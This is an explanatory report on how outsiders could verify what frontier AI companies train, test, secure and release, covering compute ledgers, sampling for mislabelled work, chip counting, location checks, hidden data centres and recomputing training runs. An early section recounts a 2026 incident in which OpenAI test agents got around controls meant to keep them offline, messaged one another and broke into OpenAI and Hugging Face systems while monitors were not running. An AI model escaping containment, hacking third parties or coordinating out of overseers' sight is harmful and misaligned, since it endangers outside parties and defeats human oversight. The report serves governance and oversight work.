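# Verifying What an AI Laboratory Trains, Tests, Secures and Releases

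## What would have to be checked, and who would check it?

In the governance of artificial intelligence, verification means producing evidence that lets one party confirm another's claim without taking its word for it. The claims come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and a few other companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. These companies tell governments and the public what they train, what tests they run, how well they guard the results and which models they put to use. Researchers borrow terms from computer security and call the party making the claim (here, usually a company) the prover and the party checking it the verifier.

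Verification differs from disclosure, monitoring and evaluation, which often go by the same name but can all happen without an outsider being able to confirm anything. Disclosure means that the company says something. Monitoring means that someone, often the company itself, watches an activity as it happens. Evaluation means that someone tests a model, for instance to learn how well it can break into computer systems. A company could publish an honest test report on one model and then deploy another, which is why Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, list ensuring that the right model is being tested among the main difficulties. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by independent scientists, says plainly that self-reporting does not replace outside checks.

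### Models, chips and operations

A model consists of its weights, often hundreds of billions of numbers, and anyone with a copy of them can run or alter the model. Training adjusts the weights, and inference runs the finished model to produce output. Both use compute, the computing power of specialised chips. Engineers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication, and in chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one chip working for one hour. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log everything it runs in GPU-hours, which are chip-hours named after the most common kind of AI chip.

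Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, give the formula that connects the two units:

operations = number of chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice. The peak of an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, is close to 10^15 operations a second at the usual numerical precision, and the training of language models typically reaches 20% to 60% of peak. For a training run of 10^26 operations at 40% utilisation, the sum is

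10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.

A cluster of 100,000 such chips would finish in 29 days. At 20% utilisation it would need 58 days, and at 60% only 19. A verifier who knew only the exact chip-hours could therefore estimate the number of operations only to within a factor of three. Lower numerical precision makes the estimate even less certain, since halving the number of bits roughly doubles the peak speed. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest comparing the figure with a second estimate, based on the size of the model and the amount of training data. Honest estimates by the two methods can differ by a factor of two, and they treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence that something is wrong.

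Another basic tool is the hash commitment. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code. The same file always gives the same code, changing a single digit gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the code. A company can therefore give a verifier the code for its weights in March without sharing the weights. If an inspector gains access to the weights in June, the inspector can recompute the code, which won't match if the weights have changed. A matching code doesn't show that a file was accurate to begin with, since a company could also commit to a false training log.

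### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from agents, which are copies of a model working through long tasks on their own, and most of these agents ran on a model that OpenAI used only internally.

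Hugging Face knew it had been attacked before OpenAI understood that its own tests had caused the attack. An OpenAI team had noticed in late May that agents were leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know the extent of this activity. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent system. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its tests on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. According to Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Hugging Face had contained the attack five days earlier.

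An outside investigation then revised the number of attackers again. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that METR, a research institute that evaluates AI models, had found that roughly 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, up from the one or two described in earlier accounts. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

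OpenAI's existing monitors covered many of its largest training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but they were not running on these tests. OpenAI says that if they had been, they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This was more than a failure of internal monitoring, because a general assurance that OpenAI monitored its models would have been largely true, and an outsider who heard it would have had no way to find the gap.

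Taylor, who set up the US government's AI testing centre, notes that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that summer that their own systems had hacked third parties during tests. A week after OpenAI's admission, more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, set out a three-step plan for "pacing", which means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Verification then became urgent, because a company that slows down loses its position and makes nobody much safer if its competitors only claim to have slowed down too.

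### Four kinds of claim

OpenAI's account of the incident happens to contain an example of each kind of claim that a verifier might want to confirm.

- **What the company trained.** OpenAI said in August that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) remained on hold. To confirm that, someone would have to know what all of its large clusters were doing.
- **How it tested.** The company now requires automated monitoring of the models' written reasoning whenever models above a certain capability use tools in tests or in reinforcement learning. A verifier would need a complete list of those tests and training runs, plus evidence that the monitor ran on every one.
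- **How it secures its models.** OpenAI said it had quarantined the weights of the model behind the incident and was tightening access to weights generally. The evidence here concerns how many copies exist and who can reach them.
- **What it releases or uses internally.** OpenAI described that model as internal-only. Its customers would never have come across it, so examining the public products could not have shown that it existed.

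### Possible verifiers

The mildest arrangement is an outside auditor. Lifland (2026) proposes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that companies regularly report how they divide their compute between kinds of work and that third-party auditors check the reports, ideally with government support. A stronger arrangement is an evaluator embedded in the company with access like an employee's. Amodei calls embedding evaluators the key step for making any promise about pacing verifiable.

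A government body could do the checking. In the United States the obvious candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the testing centre that Taylor helped to found. Taylor regrets that CAISI never placed evaluators inside the laboratories, because it had neither the money nor the access. He is also wary of a competing proposal from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a standards body that the laboratories would fund and that would test models they volunteered. He objects that this would put measurement inside the institutions being measured. His objection is fair, and it applies to some degree to any auditor paid by the company it audits.

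Rival companies have the strongest motive to inspect a laboratory closely, but they also have the weakest case for being given access. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a verifier examine evidence including weights, training code and data, which are most of what a competitor would like to steal. A rival would probably have to rely on an intermediary, or on technology that checks sensitive files and reveals only the verdict.

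A foreign state raises the same difficulty with more at stake. Arms control offers precedents for both third-party inspection, by the International Atomic Energy Agency, and direct checks, between the United States and the Soviet Union. Baker and colleagues design their methods to work even against a state determined to cheat. Most such methods are not ready, and Scher and Thiergart expect the majority to need years of research, though they argue that physical access, such as inspectors visiting data centres to count chips, can often replace the missing technology. An auditor with a contractual or legal right to enter a company's premises starts from a much easier position than a foreign inspector, which is a reason not to apply all of the pessimism about treaties to domestic verification.

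### Why compute is the usual starting point

Most proposals begin with chips, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board gives several reasons. Frontier models need enormous amounts of compute, and the amount used in training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. The chips sit in large buildings that are hard to hide. They can be counted, and a government can withhold them, whereas data and algorithms are very easy to copy. Few firms are involved, and one of them, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Baker and colleagues considered tracking other things, such as electricity or algorithms, but electricity has many other uses and an algorithm fits on a memory stick.

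There are also few users. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that estimates computing capacity from the outside, lists five companies as the largest frontier developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they use, OpenAI chiefly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic chiefly from Amazon and Google. Cloud providers already collect data on their customers' workloads for billing, so a second company holds records of the same work. This helps less when the developer and the cloud provider belong to the same group, as at Google.

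Compute records miss a good deal, including training stages too small to stand out in a ledger of chip-hours. Erben and colleagues discuss Tülu 405B, a further-trained version of Meta's model Llama 3.1 405B. One late stage of its training, which taught the model to prefer some answers to others, took about 5 × 10^20 operations, against 4 × 10^25 for the original training. By the arithmetic above, that is some 350 chip-hours against 28 million. The average gain was small (from 58.2 to 61.2 on a combined score), but Erben and colleagues warn that techniques using equally little compute can strongly improve particular abilities, including ones that bear on risk.

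Baker and colleagues accept this blind spot. They limit themselves to uses that occupy thousands of high-end chips for months, partly to keep inspectors out of other people's computers. They concede that a frontier model may be dangerous even when run at a smaller scale, and that confirming the number of operations does not show whether the model is safe. The Hugging Face incident illustrates a related limit. The agents were running inside a test that OpenAI had set up, so an accurate ledger would have listed their chip-hours under "evaluation".

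### Declared and undeclared uses

Baker and colleagues split the task of verifying a company's record of its computing in two. The verifier must check that the declared uses are what the company says they are, and that the company has left out no important use. Lifland restates this division for a company and its auditor, who must check that the computing they can see matches the claimed allocation and that no other computing is happening out of their sight.

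A declaration can be false, as when a company labels a training run as customer service. It can also be accurate and still reveal a breach, such as a required test that never took place, if the verifier looks closely enough. Undeclared work can run in a data centre the verifier knows about or in one it doesn't. A company with something to hide will pick whichever route carries the smallest risk of discovery. Baker and colleagues conclude that a system of checks is about as strong as its weakest part, leaving aside the possibility that a cheat spreads many small violations across several parts.

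Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting, a method for checking for undeclared work in known data centres. The verifier adds up the available chip-hours, subtracts those with a confirmed use, and checks whether the remainder could support a violation. The same percentage gap gives less assurance at a larger company. If a firm with 100,000 chips has confirmed uses for 95% of its capacity, the other 5% would need about 19 months to complete the 10^26-operation run worked out earlier. At a firm with a million chips, the other 5% could complete it in 58 days.

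The remainder is also of little use if the total is wrong. Erben and colleagues note that a determined developer could split a training run among several cloud providers, and then no single provider's records would look unusual.

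## How can all of a company's computing be accounted for?

To account for a company's computing, an auditor needs a record of what every chip did and a count of the chips that doesn't depend on the company's word. Lifland proposed such a record on 10 November 2026 under the name verified compute allocation disclosures, and Dean and Larsen published a detailed design a week later. All three write for the AI Futures Project, a research group that wants frontier companies to start slowing down as soon as possible. Dean and Larsen chose to publish quickly and say they are not very confident in any given detail.

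### From the log to the published figures

The company starts by recording every workload, or separate job its chips run, in one database. Each entry gives the GPU-hours, the type of chip, the time window and the person or account responsible. For example, an entry might record that a researcher used 96,000 GPU-hours to run a training script on a named dataset.

The other fields depend on the kind of work. For a research job, the log holds the code and data, along with pointers to any jobs or agents the job started and any agent that launched it. For customer traffic, the log shows which model answered, how many tokens (fragments of words) it handled and whether the exchange was later used in training. It also keeps the text of the exchange, unless the company has agreed not to retain the customer's data. For a monitoring job, the log points to the workload being monitored.

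That last field would have been useful in July 2026. An auditor who searched the full log for unmonitored internal jobs would have found the OpenAI tests that led to the Hugging Face intrusion.

The next step is to convert different chips to one unit. The example log contains four kinds of chip, two from Nvidia, one from Google and one from Amazon, and they do different amounts of computing in an hour. Dean and Larsen suggest using a common unit such as the H100-equivalent and having the company publish its conversion ratios. The choice of ratio can change the result substantially. Suppose a company serves its customers on 100,000 H100s and does its research on 100,000 newer chips. If each newer chip counts as two H100s, research takes 67% of the total, and if each counts as three, research takes 75%. The company could honestly use either ratio, because a chip may be twice as fast at one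 kind of calculation and three times as fast at another.

There are few agreed standards for counting a company's computing. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) reported that the only openly available guidelines came from the Frontier Model Forum, a collaboration between major technology companies, and that there was still no settled view of which activities a developer should count. The paper's first principle is to count everything a project uses, although it accepts practical approximations.

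People and AI classifiers then sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with two invented disclosures, one for a company racing ahead and one for a company that has moved compute away from capabilities research.

| Use of compute | Racing ahead | Slowed down |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
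| Customer traffic that feeds into training | 2% | about 1% |
| Classifiers that look for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The capabilities total includes the traffic that feeds into training, which brings it to 66% in the first case and 20% in the second. Models that run inside the company have no separate row. Their hours count towards capabilities or other research, depending on what the models were doing. The distinction matters because running a finished model is technically the same operation whoever benefits from it. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* describes different consequences for different purposes: extra inference for customers would change the business of AI, while extra inference inside training could become a form of recursive self-improvement, in which models help to build better models.

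The idle row covers spare machines, downtime and new racks that haven't started work. At a very large company, 7% of the chips would be enough for a frontier training run, but much of the idle time would be scattered spares and short interruptions that nobody could combine into one large run. An auditor should still ask for evidence that the chips reported as idle were idle, such as power sensor readings.

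Dean and Larsen imagine a new disclosure every two weeks. It would give the percentages, explain how the company and the auditor reached them, list the discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve and estimate the error rate. They want the company to publish through a channel that carries penalties for false statements, starting with the safety framework required by California's SB 53 and moving later to financial disclosures or a dedicated regulation. They accept that executives might still lie, or that staff might conspire without the leadership's knowledge. They hope that a chief executive who faces real liability will order a thorough internal check before signing.

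### The boundary between capabilities and safety research

Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also makes models safer. For example, a training method that stops a model from cheating on programming tests makes the model more trustworthy and probably a better programmer too, so all of the project's compute would count as capabilities research. They admit that a crisp definition is hard to give, but argue that the exact wording matters little as long as a company can't get large capability gains out of compute it has labelled as something else. Meeting that condition is most of the difficulty, since a company under a cap has a strong incentive to look for work that produces such gains under another label.

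*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) gives three criteria for a definition. Restricting the listed activities should slow AI progress substantially, it should still do so when companies relabel or adjust their work, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify a given project. Simply counting everything an AI company does meets all three criteria. Westover and Sheffield want a narrower definition because companies should be able to use their remaining compute for safety, and because outside access to models spreads both power and information about what the models can do.

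They don't expect the line to track real effects on capabilities closely. They would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than exempt work that speeds up progress, and they treat activities that need little compute as negligible. They suggest dropping the exemptions for narrow safety work, narrow product development or both if auditors find the definition too hard to apply. Ignoring small jobs makes sense for a rule about the overall speed of progress, but the rule would not address the short final training stages that can strengthen a particular dangerous ability with a few hundred chip-hours.

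If some of the most useful safety research also improves models, a strict line between safety and capabilities research would make safety teams compete with capabilities teams for compute under the same cap. A looser line could let some capabilities research escape the cap. An economic model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) indicates how much could depend on where the line is drawn. In the model, a company divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers, while a regulator tries to reduce the risk of catastrophe without harming customers too much or delaying any advance for too long. When full-speed development carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, moving compute from customers to safety early on lowers the chance to 51%. When it carries a 25% chance, the same policy lowers it to 14%. Both results are within one percentage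 point of those from the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research.

These numbers follow from the model's assumptions and aren't forecasts. But if Gan is roughly right, a regulator might care more about the safety row of the disclosure than the capabilities row, and a minimum share for safety does little if a company can count capabilities work toward it. Gan also finds that committing to fixed shares in advance has little downside unless safety work advances capabilities, which is also what makes the boundary between them hard to draw.

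The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, proposes a rule that would require even finer sorting. The rule would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, set thresholds for them, and encourage companies that cross a threshold to move resources to other uses, such as inference and new applications. An auditor would have to separate research that AI systems carry out from research that people direct. Dean and Larsen's pointers to the agent that launched each job would help, but many projects will involve both kinds of research.

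### Restrictions that never mention compute

Lifland goes further and argues that nearly every restriction on AI research short of switching off the chips needs such a ledger, including restrictions that never mention compute. A rule can slow a company only by limiting something that goes into research, such as training runs, experiments or the models that researchers use. Even a rule that only requires a safeguard has to stop some of the work when the safeguard is missing. A company could break any of these rules by doing the forbidden work on chips that the auditor wasn't watching effectively, so the auditor has to know about all the chips and what they are doing.

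One test is the waiting period that Amodei suggests in his second essay on pacing, from 30 November 2026. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the proposal: for perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company may not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future ones. This limits what the model may be used for but sets no limit on chips. If a company finished such a model on 1 March, its researchers would have to keep using older ones for that work until at least 30 April.

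To confirm that a company had observed the waiting period, an auditor would need to know everywhere the new model was running and for whom. A single copy on an unlisted cluster could write code for the next model throughout that period. If the company had already released the model, the auditor would also need to monitor customer use, because the company's researchers could use the model through an outside account and bring the results back. Verifying the waiting period therefore requires a complete inventory of chips and a log showing which model ran in each job.

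The auditor could check compliance with this rule without most of the other accounting, such as converting chips to a common unit or working out what share of compute went to research. Someone would still have to decide whether a given use of the model improved future capabilities, but a stricter rule that banned all internal use would make that judgment unnecessary. Lifland partly concedes that the other accounting is not needed when he says that public disclosure of the percentages is less necessary than the verified records behind them.

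The word "required" is also too strong, because a ledger isn't the only evidence. An evaluator working inside the company could interview researchers and look at the tools they use every day. A full ledger adds the most when a small team with a few thousand chips breaks a ban, because that is much easier to hide from colleagues than a violation involving hundreds of people. Dean and Larsen make the more defensible claim that limits on compute evidently need something like the ledger, and that it is highly desirable for other restrictions.

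Approval before training fits Lifland's argument better. A regulator who refuses permission for a large run must be able to tell whether the company is carrying it out anyway, and a large run would stand out in a complete account of chip-hours. The same applies to what Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, describes as a popular alternative to limits on compute. Under it, a company must argue convincingly that a model is safe before deploying it, and must halt development if outside auditors aren't convinced. Westover objects that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Even if someone did, the auditors would need a way to check that development had halted.

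Blunter rules require less detailed accounting. The simplest option in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, which a government could enforce by making companies use all their compute for inference. An auditor would then not have to distinguish between kinds of research, but would still have to separate inference for customers from inference that produces training data.

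Lifland has another reason for wanting a ledger that covers experiments as well as large training runs. If a rule delays only the runs, researchers will keep finding better algorithms, and progress may come in a burst once the regulator approves the next run. Rivals could also steal the unused ideas. Supporters of pacing still disagree about whether to limit compute or the use of new models. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, prefers to block internal deployment. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (posting as elifland and romeo, 2026) rate caps on research compute as about as good or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two.

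### How much an audit can establish

The UN Scientific Advisory Board is optimistic about audits of this kind. Its brief lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things outsiders can verify today or in the near future. That seems fair for the amount. Dean and Larsen are more cautious about how well their own scheme can verify allocation, and argue that the basic audit isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown. A company that only wants to inform the public has little reason to cheat, but one that has promised to hold back while its rivals may not be doing so has a strong reason. They worry most about research on computing that the ledger doesn't cover and capabilities work reported under another label. Both can happen without anyone lying outright, as staff learn which descriptions keep the reported figure low.

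They argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error at about 6% even under significant pressure of this kind. This figure is an estimate, not a measurement from an audit of a real company. It assumes that the company accepts the stronger audit and that the extra measures work against outside computing as well as false labels.

Whether a 6% error is acceptable depends on the rule. Dean and Larsen suggest capping capabilities research at 15% of compute, which they roughly estimate would delay an intelligence explosion (a rapid spiral of AI systems improving AI) by a year if companies began in January 2027. If the 6% means six percentage points of total compute, a company reporting 15% might really be using 21%. That is two fifths over the cap but far below the 64% in the example of a company racing ahead, so an outsider could be confident that the company had slowed down considerably.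 The same error would be much more serious during a waiting period, because 6% of a company's million chips is 60,000, which is plenty to run a forbidden model.

Random sampling is one way to find false labels. Dean and Larsen want each disclosure to describe a number of non-capabilities projects, for example 30, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they used. A project that used ten times as much compute is ten times as likely to come up, so splitting one large mislabelled project into many small ones doesn't lower the odds of drawing some of it. If a fraction *f* of the sampled compute is mislabelled, each draw misses it with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*. This gives

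detection probability = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

With 6% mislabelled and 30 draws, the chance of drawing at least one mislabelled project is 1 − 0.94^30, or about 84%.

The auditor also has to recognise a mislabelled project when it is sampled. If that happens only half the time, the effective fraction falls from 6% to 3% and the chance of detection falls to 60%. If all thirty sampled projects are correctly labelled, the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that less than about 9.5% of the sampled compute was mislabelled. Lowering that limit to 6% would require 49 such projects.

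Repeated disclosures are much more likely to reveal mislabelling than a single one. If a company mislabels 1% of the sampled compute, one disclosure has a 26% chance of including an example. After six disclosures, which take twelve weeks, the chance rises to 84% if the company continues mislabelling at that rate. Catching it also depends on the auditor recognising the example.

The fraction in the formula is a share of the compute the auditor samples from, not of all the company's compute. In Dean and Larsen's slowed-down example, research outside capabilities takes 11% of all compute. Hiding six percentage points of the company's total there would make more than half the category false, and five draws would have a 98% chance of finding some of the hidden work. Sampling is therefore very good at exposing a large lie in a small category. But if the auditor draws only from research projects,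 as the word "projects" suggests, the sample would never include work disguised as customer traffic or idle time. An auditor would have to sample those categories separately.

Reading what the log turns up takes time and money. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident gives some idea of the cost, although it went much deeper than sorting a log would. Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that METR had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work to examine, many of them millions of tokens long. It gave much of the reading to AI models and spent roughly $400,000 on them, or about $300 a transcript. It also had to ask OpenAI to raise its processing limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million and then to 400 million. At the end, METR still had doubts about whether the AI reviewers had described the agents' work accurately. Dean and Larsen's scheme also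 relies on AI classifiers, so an auditor would want people to recheck some of the classifiers' decisions. Recomputation, which means repeating a sampled job on trusted machines, could test whether the job's log entry was true.

### Counting the chips

Even a perfect audit of the log would miss any chip that isn't recorded in it. To find those chips, an auditor needs evidence from sources the company doesn't control, such as chip sellers, cloud providers and electricity suppliers.

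Most of the practical work on counting chips comes from export control, where the US government wants to know whether chips sold abroad have ended up in forbidden places. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reviews methods that an agency, exporter or accredited auditor could have in place within about a year. It rates on-site inspection as highly effective but costly. Before the inspection, the company hands over serial numbers, delivery records and a map of the racks. Inspectors then check a random sample of chips against these records.

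Inspectors also have to make sure the machines are real. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The scheme allegedly involved showing inspectors dummy servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, in place of equipment that was already gone. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that the equipment works and examining the labels for tampering.

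An auditor of a frontier company would have to reverse the export inspector's procedure. The export inspector starts from a list of chips and looks for any that are missing, but a sample from the list can't reveal chips that aren't on it. To find those, the auditor has to choose racks on the data-centre floor and look them up in the company's records, then do the same with purchase orders, leases and electricity bills.

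An auditor could check a company's chip inventory against its suppliers' sales records. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses figures from Epoch AI, which traces 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes about 1.1 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. The comparison works best when a company buys directly from the chip designer, but many chips pass through server builders, distributors and small resellers. Avellar and Grunewald consider export paperwork on its own useful only against cheats of low to moderate sophistication.

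Their more unusual suggestion is to name a chip by its serial number and ask the owner to deliver it to a nearby US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. An owner whose chip had gone to another country would struggle to meet the deadline. The disruption would be small, because data centres already replace failed chips, about nine a year for every 2,000 in one study. The method suits a government that can't easily send inspectors abroad, but an auditor with the right to enter a company's buildings would hardly need it.

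### Rented capacity

For OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent most of their chips, the cloud provider's records are at least as important as anything an auditor could find in a warehouse. The basic check is to compare the company's ledger with the provider's bills. If the ledger shows 40 million chip-hours with one provider and that provider billed for 43 million, the company has to explain the other three million, which is about 4% of what a 10^26-operation training run would take. Differences in how the two firms count downtime could easily produce a gap of that size, but the auditor would know where to look.

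A company could also rent from a provider that it hasn't named. Comparing the books can't expose this, so someone has to ask all the large providers whether they serve the company or anyone acting for it. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue that compute providers should have legal obligations connected with AI development, and treat them as intermediaries between regulators and developers. To answer reliably, a provider has to know who its customers are. Avellar and Grunewald describe customer checks that use company filings and other public information to uncover hidden ownership. They would have exporters run these checks before a sale, but consider them useless for monitoring what happens afterwards. They also think that comparing a customer's stated purpose with its line of business gives only weak evidence, because a customer whose business seems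 to fit that purpose can still use its computers for something else.

Avellar and Grunewald also list audits of the capacity that cloud providers supply to each customer. They rate these audits as moderately effective and fairly intrusive, and no export authority uses them yet. The audits would suit frontier companies well because a few providers hold most of the contracts. The auditor or a government office would still have to add up the figures across providers.

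Lifland points out that a company could do AI research without renting chips by using another firm's public model. The other firm would then record the computing as serving customers. Finding this research requires checking what the company spends on outside services. Dean and Larsen recommend that each disclosure state that the company does no such outside research, so that hiding it would require a false statement.

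### Checking where chips are

A chip can also help to prove its own location. Many advanced chips can sign a reply to a message with a secret key they hold. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server at a known place sends a message and receives the signed reply five milliseconds later, the chip can't be more than 500 kilometres away by fibre, because the signal has to travel both ways. Repeating the test from several servers narrows down the area.

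Avellar and Grunewald estimate that such a system would cost less than $1 million for the chips' built-in software and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the network of servers. Engineers have built a simple prototype for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own version, which will reportedly appear first on its newer Blackwell chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks on exported chips, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026.

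The method works only on chips that are installed and connected, not on chips in transit or in storage. Avellar and Grunewald add that manipulating the network can lengthen or shorten the measured delay, and that an attacker who takes over one of the servers can falsify its measurements. Physical security is also an open problem. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, a report on a workshop of hardware and policy researchers, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) call for stronger protection against tampering by well-resourced attackers, possibly including states.

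A location check is most useful to a government that wants to know whether chips have left an approved country. For a single company, it confirms that registered chips are roughly at the locations listed in the inventory. It isn't precise enough to identify the building, and it doesn't show what the chips are computing.

### Finding hidden data centres

The last possibility is a data centre that appears in no records. This is fairly unlikely for a single company in a country with working courts, because it would have to buy or rent the chips, pay for the electricity and employ staff without leaving a trail that an auditor with access to its accounts could follow. A state could more easily hide one, because it can control the paperwork, the electricity company and the courts. In Iraq, according to Avellar and Grunewald, the International Atomic Energy Agency failed to detect a secret weapons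 programme partly because it relied on inspecting individual facilities.

Satellites can look for hidden sites without a state's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres down to about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. Cooling equipment usually reveals a data centre. A 10-megawatt facility may cover only about 2,000 square metres but needs large chillers or cooling towers, which few ordinary buildings of that size have. At one megawatt, or 1,000 H100s, the cooling units resemble those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets, and a hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

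The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit comes mainly from an image classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025. It correctly identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size, the largest of which drew 3.2 megawatts. Four misses are weak evidence for a general limit. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the limit is based on a single piece of open research and that intelligence agencies may do better.

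Electricity records become less useful at about the same point. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, few enough to investigate one by one. There were 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, but millions of ordinary businesses also use that much power. A government can easily ask its own utilities for this information, but a foreign government would need those utilities to cooperate.

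All of these limits assume that nobody is deliberately hiding chips. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the upper end would be difficult. Their rough ceiling is the number of chips that nobody can trace to an owner, which they expect to be around a million after further work. A million chips as fast as the H100 could complete a 10^26-operation run in three days if gathered in one place, but the untraced chips are probably scattered among many small owners.

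Whether the remaining gap matters depends on the size of run that a treaty prohibits. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need more than nine months to perform 10^26 operations, which leaves time for an informant to come forward or for someone to notice a delivery. The international proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set their strict limits between 10^24 and 10^27 operations. At the low end, 1,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 operations in 29 days, at a site too small for satellites to identify reliably.

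## How can an outsider confirm what a training run did?

A complete ledger might show that 20,000 of a company's chips spent all of March training one model on licensed books. Chip counts and electricity bills could confirm that the chips were busy, but an auditor would still have to trust the company about the books. Training a chatbot takes the same hardware as training a hacking tool, and only the code and data differ. An outsider has to examine the training itself to tell them apart, and the usual proposal is to recompute small parts of it.

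Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, worked out how recomputation could enforce rules on AI training. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) The design relies on a model's weights at any moment being almost exactly determined by the run up to that point, including the random starting values, the settings and the order of the data. Even the share of the weights held on a single chip in a large run contains millions or billions of numbers, and a different run would be extremely unlikely to produce the same ones.

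Under Shavit's proposal, the company's chips must run firmware (built-in software) that pauses them at random moments, hashes the weights in their memory and stores the hash where the company can't alter it. The moments must be random because the company could otherwise swap in harmless weights just beforehand. The company must also keep a training transcript, which contains the training data in the order it was used, the settings, and checkpoints (full copies of the weights saved at intervals).

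### One check from commitment to verdict

Suppose a run has 100,000 steps, each of which adjusts the weights after one batch of data, and the company saves a checkpoint every 100 steps. That divides the run into 1,000 segments. A check could then go as follows.

1. Before the run, the company gives the verifier hashes of its settings and of the data in their planned order.
2. During the run, the firmware on one chip hashes the weights that the chip holds on 14 March. The company keeps a copy of those weights.
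3. After the run, the company hands over hashes of all its checkpoints. An inspector picks that chip at random, confirms its serial number, looks for signs of tampering and reads the stored hash.
4. The company states that the hash comes from step 41,237, so the verifier asks for the segment from step 41,200 to step 41,300.
5. The company loads the checkpoint for step 41,200, the next 100 batches and the saved chip weights onto an isolated computer that both sides trust. The computer hashes these files and confirms that they match the hashes from the earlier steps.
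6. The computer repeats the 100 training steps. It compares its own weights with the chip's at step 41,237 and with the company's checkpoint at step 41,300.

The segment passes if

‖W − W′‖ < ε

where W is the checkpoint the company saved, W′ is the one the computer produced, and ε is a small tolerance. The same computer can then run programs that test the transcript against the rules, for instance by counting operations or searching the data. It tells the verifier only whether the company passed. Shavit would treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit.

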